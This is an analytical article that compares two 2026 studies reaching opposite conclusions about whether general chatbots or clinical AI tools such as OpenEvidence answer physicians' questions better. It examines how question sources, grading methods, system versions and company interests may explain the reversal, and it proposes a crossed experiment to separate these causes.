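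The preprint gave no seed for the draw. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee asked for the sampling procedures and random seeds, and the researchers replied that they drew both samples with seed 62. Neither the preprint nor the replies identify the MedQA split the questions came from, so readers cannot repeat the draw from the seed alone. The split also matters for contamination, because a draw from all the US questions would have taken about 400 of the 500 questions from the training split.

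The researchers ran the general models through APIs, with web search on and temperature set to zero. The clinical tools had no public API, so the researchers typed every question into a browser.

The referee also objected that the only grader was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, when the benchmark was also OpenAI's and OpenAI's GPT-5 had won the comparison. In response, the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of three models. They also dropped a statistical comparison between the two clinical tools as a group and the three general models.

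They added a test with 100 queries that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's private GPT service. This test included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, as a sixth system. Three of twelve physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it.

The table gives the preprint's scores with their 95% intervals, the article's HealthBench scores as reported in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, and the average ratings from the peer review file.

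| System | MedQA, preprint | HealthBench, preprint | HealthBench, article | Clinician queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5, then 5.2) | 96.2% (94.1–97.6) | 97.0% (96.0–98.0) | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini (3 Pro, then 3.1 Pro) | 94.6% (92.3–96.3) | 90.5% (88.7–92.3) | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5, then Opus 4.6) | 91.4% (88.6–93.6) | 87.7% (85.5–89.9) | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% (86.6–92.0) | 74.3% (71.4–77.2) | 62.6% | 3.24 |
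| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% (85.3–90.9) | 75.2% (72.3–78.1) | 61.3% | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | | | | 3.27 |

In the article, Gemini 3.1 Pro led on MedQA with 97.4%, while the clinical tools' scores were the same as in the preprint. The team had queried the general models again in February 2026 but kept the clinical tools' MedQA and HealthBench answers from September and November 2025. The general models' answers were therefore three to five months newer, which probably widened the MedQA gap, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over OpenEvidence in the preprint was not significant. The time difference cannot explain the HealthBench gap, which was already at least 12 points when the systems were of similar age.

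OpenEvidence's HealthBench score fell by 11.7 points between the preprint and the article, and UpToDate's fell by 13.9. If the article reused the preprint's answers unchanged, both drops came entirely from the change in grading.

Gemini's 7.8-point lead over OpenEvidence on MedQA is about five standard errors, even without pairing the two tools' results by question. Trying different seeds could not realistically have produced a lead that large.

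UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the clinicians' queries, Google AI Overview 6%, and the other four systems 1% to 3% each. In total, 29 to 37 of the 600 answers are missing, and all six systems answered only 63 to 81 of the 100 queries. If the averages exclude refusals, counting each refusal as a 1 would lower UpToDate's rating from 3.17 to about 2.76. OpenEvidence refused so rarely that the way refusals are counted hardly affects its position.

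OpenEvidence's lowest rating was 2.84, for clarity. If its overall rating is a simple average of the four ratings, the other three averaged about 3.37, and raising clarity to that level would close about half of its gap with Claude. The researchers describe OpenEvidence's correctness as comparable, and they found no significant difference between systems in harmful content or invented facts.

### OpenEvidence ahead: the study of its users' questions

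Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used questions that US physicians had asked on OpenEvidence's own platform from 7 to 14 June 2026. They excluded follow-up questions, questions not in English, questions that might identify a patient, and tasks such as translation or summarising. They then sampled 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, half of them with patient information, and had Claude Opus 4.6 reword each question slightly.

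That made 3,600 questions, but physicians rated only 620 of them, in 30 specialties. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians; 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Each saw questions from their own specialty, so the final mix depended partly on which specialists took part, and the 620 questions are not a simple random sample of what doctors ask OpenEvidence. The mix would bias the comparison only if OpenEvidence's lead varied between specialties.

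For each question, a physician compared two answers from different systems, shown in the same layout without the systems' names, and chose the better one or called them about equal. Physicians made this choice separately for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Two thirds of the physicians saw only the text, and the main analysis used their ratings. The others also saw the citations.

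The main result was the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. The table shows this difference for accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The second column comes from 187 HealthBench questions that Feng and colleagues included as a check.

| System | OpenEvidence users' questions | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 (18.4 to 30.8) | +14.1 (3.3 to 25.3) |
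| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 (−9.3 to 6.3) | −9.1 (−20.4 to 2.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 (−9.5 to 5.3) | −2.9 (−18.5 to 11.6) |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 (−29.1 to −13.3) | −8.0 (−21.4 to 5.5) |

The win difference of 24.7 points reflects which answers physicians judged more accurate, not how often each tool was right. In comparisons with GPT-5.5, for example, physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time, GPT-5.5 more accurate 14.7% of the time, and the two about equal in the rest. When only "much better" counted as a win, OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy fell to 9.6 points. OpenEvidence also led on the other four measures, with its largest lead, 38.8 points, in source quality.

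OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians. None of the authors is affiliated with the company, and Feng ran the pre-planned analysis without knowing which system was which. The team has published the questions, answers and ratings.

According to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), OpenEvidence approached the study's researchers three days after the *Nature Medicine* article came out, which would be 15 June. The study's first survey emails went out on 16 June. That left people outside the company little time to check how it had filtered and drawn the questions.

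### How the two designs differ

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 MedQA, 500 HealthBench, 100 clinician queries | 620 clinician queries, 187 HealthBench |
| Source of the clinician queries | NYU Langone's GPT service | OpenEvidence |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence answers | September 2025 and February 2026, by browser | June 2026, by API |
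| Layout of answers | As each system produced it | The same for all systems |
| Metric | Accuracy, rubric score, or rating from 1 to 4 | Preference between two answers |
| Graders | Answer key, three language models, or 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Main exclusions | HealthBench conversations with several turns | Follow-ups, non-English questions, possible patient identifiers, other tasks, ratings made in under 10 seconds |
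| Public data for the clinician queries | Rubric and sample queries | All questions, answers and ratings |

Feng and colleagues suggest that the reversal may come from the source of the questions, the number of graders, the matching of specialists to topics, or the use of paired answers instead of separate scores. They also say better prompts might have helped the general models. Some of these explanations can be tested with the published results.

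### What the source of the questions could explain

Doctors choose which tool to use, so the questions sent to a service may be the ones it handles well. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, says in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, each study took its clinician queries from a source that favoured the winning type of tool. In the first study, the advantage would extend to general chatbots as a group, since Gemini scored slightly higher than GPT on queries sent to a GPT service.

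In a later paper, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems in Chinese, using the same automated grader for all the open-ended tasks. OpenEvidence ranked seventh on short cases that stated the clinical question, but first on real laboratory reports where the system had to find the problem itself. The reports were also scored on different criteria, so the type of question may not be the only reason its rank changed.

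Question length is a weaker explanation. Palmer reports that NYU's physicians tended to ask short questions and that the questions in Feng's study were far longer. But Feng and colleagues published a random sample of 20 questions, and each is a single sentence or phrase, such as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

The source of the questions cannot explain the whole reversal, because the two studies also got opposite results on HealthBench. General models led OpenEvidence on it by 14 to 25 points in the first study, and OpenEvidence led in the second. That lead was smaller than OpenEvidence's lead on its own users' questions, but the 10.6-point difference between the two leads is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be chance.

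The two teams used different subsets of HealthBench. Feng and colleagues kept only English questions about clinical decisions, while Vishwanath and colleagues sampled single-turn prompts of every kind. But in the preprint, OpenEvidence came last or tied for last in all seven themes, including emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty, so removing some themes would not have put it ahead under that grading. The disagreement on HealthBench must therefore come largely from the grading, the systems or how the teams ran them.

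### What the grading could explain

The winner in each study does not seem to have depended on whether physicians or language models graded the answers. In the first, general models led both on HealthBench, which language models graded, and on the clinicians' queries, which physicians graded. In the second, Feng and colleagues gave three language models the same pairs of answers the physicians had seen. The models generally ranked OpenEvidence first, as the physicians had, but they ranked the other systems differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

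Separate ratings and paired preferences can produce different winners. Suppose system A gets a 4 and system B a 3 on 60 of 100 questions, A gets a 1 and B a 4 on 25, and they tie on 15. A's win rate is 35 percentage points higher than B's, but its average rating is 0.15 lower. This pattern is unlikely to explain OpenEvidence's win, since OpenEvidence still led when only strong preferences were counted.

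The grading criteria are a more plausible cause. The first study's physicians rated clarity, where OpenEvidence did worst. The second study left out clarity and added source quality and verifiability, which suit a tool built around medical literature. The studies differ less on factual accuracy than in their overall results, because the first found OpenEvidence's correctness comparable and the second found it better. HealthBench's rubric may also give points for things that specialists care little about. Kucharski quotes OpenEvidence's complaint that one of its answers scored 20% lower for leaving out a particular email header, though one example does not show how common this is.

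Individual ratings were unreliable in both studies. In the first, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement with the same scale as kappa, was only 0.10 to 0.20. Between 89% and 95% of ratings were within one point of each other, but this is weak evidence of reliability on a four-point scale where the averages were all above 3. In the second study, weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the criteria and 0.09 for verifiability. Random disagreement makes averages less precise, but it would not favour general models in one study and OpenEvidence in the other. All 12 physicians in the first study ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

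A consistent difference between the two groups of physicians could do so. In the second study, physicians with an OpenEvidence account gave it an accuracy win difference of 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 among those without one. Familiarity may explain the 11-point gap, but OpenEvidence also led among physicians without accounts. Those physicians had still chosen to answer an email from OpenEvidence, and only 1.0% of those contacted completed the evaluation, so they may have been unusually interested in such tools.

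Answer length explains more of GPT-5.5's result than of OpenEvidence's. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its accuracy win difference was −23.2 points when its answer was shorter and +2.1 when it was longer. OpenEvidence's was +17.2 points when its answer was shorter and +35.9 when it was longer.

### What the systems and access could explain

The use of newer general models in the second study cannot explain why OpenEvidence won it. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the first used a preview version. Gemini beat OpenEvidence on all three tests in the first study and lost to it in the second. The newer versions of GPT and Claude should have improved the general models' results, if they had any effect.

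OpenEvidence itself may have improved. Its answers in the second study came four months after its answers to the NYU queries and nine months after its answers to the first study's HealthBench prompts. The company gives no version numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how much the product changed.

Using the browser may also have put OpenEvidence at a disadvantage in the first study. Feng and colleagues used its API because copying answers from the web page can cut them off or spoil their formatting. Such damage would fit the first study's finding on clarity. Physicians in that study could add notes to low ratings, and 13 of the 18 notes about disorganised answers concerned OpenEvidence.

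The referee had suggested matching the length or format of the answers. Vishwanath and colleagues declined, arguing that layout is part of what a clinician gets from a product. That is reasonable if the physicians saw the same layout as on OpenEvidence's site, but not if copying had changed it. Browser access alone does not guarantee a poor result for OpenEvidence, because Zhao and colleagues also used its web page and it ranked first on their laboratory reports.

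The opposite results probably have several causes. On HealthBench, the main candidates are the grading criteria, changes in OpenEvidence and the way each team collected its answers. For the clinicians' queries, the choice of source may also have contributed. The published data cannot show how much each contributed, because almost everything changed at once.

### The companies' objections and the researchers' interests

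Spichak reports that OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the first study and demanded a public apology. It accused the researchers of ignoring contamination and failing to disclose a conflict of interest.

The contamination objection is fair for MedQA and HealthBench, whose questions are public. It does not apply to the 100 NYU queries, which were never public and on which general models also ranked above clinical tools. OpenEvidence points out that the team added this test only after the referees had criticised the first two. But a referee had asked for blinded physician ratings, and the journal's editor had asked for a solution to contamination, so the addition is not a sign of cherry-picking. A stronger criticism is that the researchers did not explain how they chose the 100 queries.

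OpenEvidence's dismissal of exam questions is also hard to reconcile with its marketing. In 2025 it announced that its system was the first AI to score 100% on the US medical licensing exam. The system scored 89.6% on MedQA when Vishwanath and colleagues tested it, though the two tests used different questions.

UpToDate called the sample "limited" and "non-reproducible". The NYU queries are indeed non-reproducible, because the researchers released only the rubric and some examples. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, also argued that language models grading HealthBench favour answers that resemble their own. The study used the three general models it was testing as graders, but none of the clinical tools. Vishwanath and colleagues accept this limitation and treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence.

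OpenEvidence alleges a conflict of interest. It says that the researchers had asked for its API to power a competing product at NYU and that the study appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stands by its results and disclosed its relevant interests under the rules of the journal and the university. In the preprint, Oermann declared consulting work for Google, which makes one of the winning models, and shares in three companies. The other authors declared no relevant interests.

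OpenEvidence had a much more direct interest in the second study, since it supplied the questions and ran the survey for a test of its own product. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this concern and respond with their HealthBench results, their separate results for physicians without accounts, and the public data. These checks help, but they cannot show whether the company's API gives the same answers as the product doctors use, or whether another sample from the platform would give the same result.

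*Nature Medicine* has also published a response by Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati, *Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison*. According to Zhao and colleagues, who cite it, the response questions the first study's conclusion because that study's benchmarks were too narrow. The same objection applies to Feng and colleagues' 620 questions, which cover one week on one platform.

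A third comparison favours the clinical tools on safety. Palmer describes a test called NOHARM, built from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. The results do not include UpToDate. OpenEvidence did not run this test. However, the researchers first tested major clinical tools by hand on 100 of the questions and showed each company its results. Some of the companies then granted API access. A company with poor results could have declined, so the four tools may not be typical.

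### An experiment that would separate the causes

A crossed experiment tests every combination of the suspected causes, so researchers can see which one changes the result. Here the main factors are the source of the questions and the grading method. The same versions of OpenEvidence, GPT, Gemini and Claude would answer questions from NYU Langone and OpenEvidence in the same week. An outside team would draw the questions, using the same exclusion rules for both sources.

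A randomly chosen half of the physicians would then rate each answer separately from 1 to 4, and the other half would choose between two answers at a time. Both groups would use the same criteria, including accuracy and clarity, and each physician would judge answers to questions from their own specialty. To put the results on one scale, the researchers would turn the separate ratings into wins and losses by checking which answer to each question got the higher rating.

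| Result | Most likely cause of the reversal |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence leads on its own users' questions and trails on NYU's, with both grading methods | Source of the questions |
| OpenEvidence leads in paired choices and trails in separate ratings, on both sets of questions | Grading method |
| OpenEvidence leads in all four combinations | Changes in the systems, access or criteria since the first study |
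| OpenEvidence trails in all four combinations | How the second study recruited physicians or collected its data |

The 100 NYU queries would be too few to detect a 20-point change in the win difference between two question sources. If physicians prefer one answer in 60% of comparisons and call the rest equal, detecting it takes about 235 questions from each source at 80% power. Comparing OpenEvidence with three general models on all 470 questions would require about 1,400 paired choices and 1,900 separate ratings. Together, that is about twice the 1,545 paired choices Feng and colleagues collected in six days.

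Smaller tests could isolate the other causes. To measure how much the product has changed, NYU Langone could resubmit its queries to OpenEvidence and have physicians compare the new answers with those saved in February 2026. Sending 100 questions through the browser and the API on the same day would show whether copying makes answers less clear. Recruiting some physicians through a medical society, with no mention of OpenEvidence, would test the effect of the company's invitation.

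Researchers could collect a third set of questions by asking a random sample of doctors to write down each clinical question as it arises, before deciding which tool to use. This set would not favour the kind of question that doctors already send to one product, and it would be closer to the target population that both studies were meant to describe.

Part of this work could start now, because Feng and colleagues have published all their questions and answers. The 12 NYU physicians could rate those answers using their own four criteria. If they ranked OpenEvidence first, their grading method would not explain why it lost in the first study.
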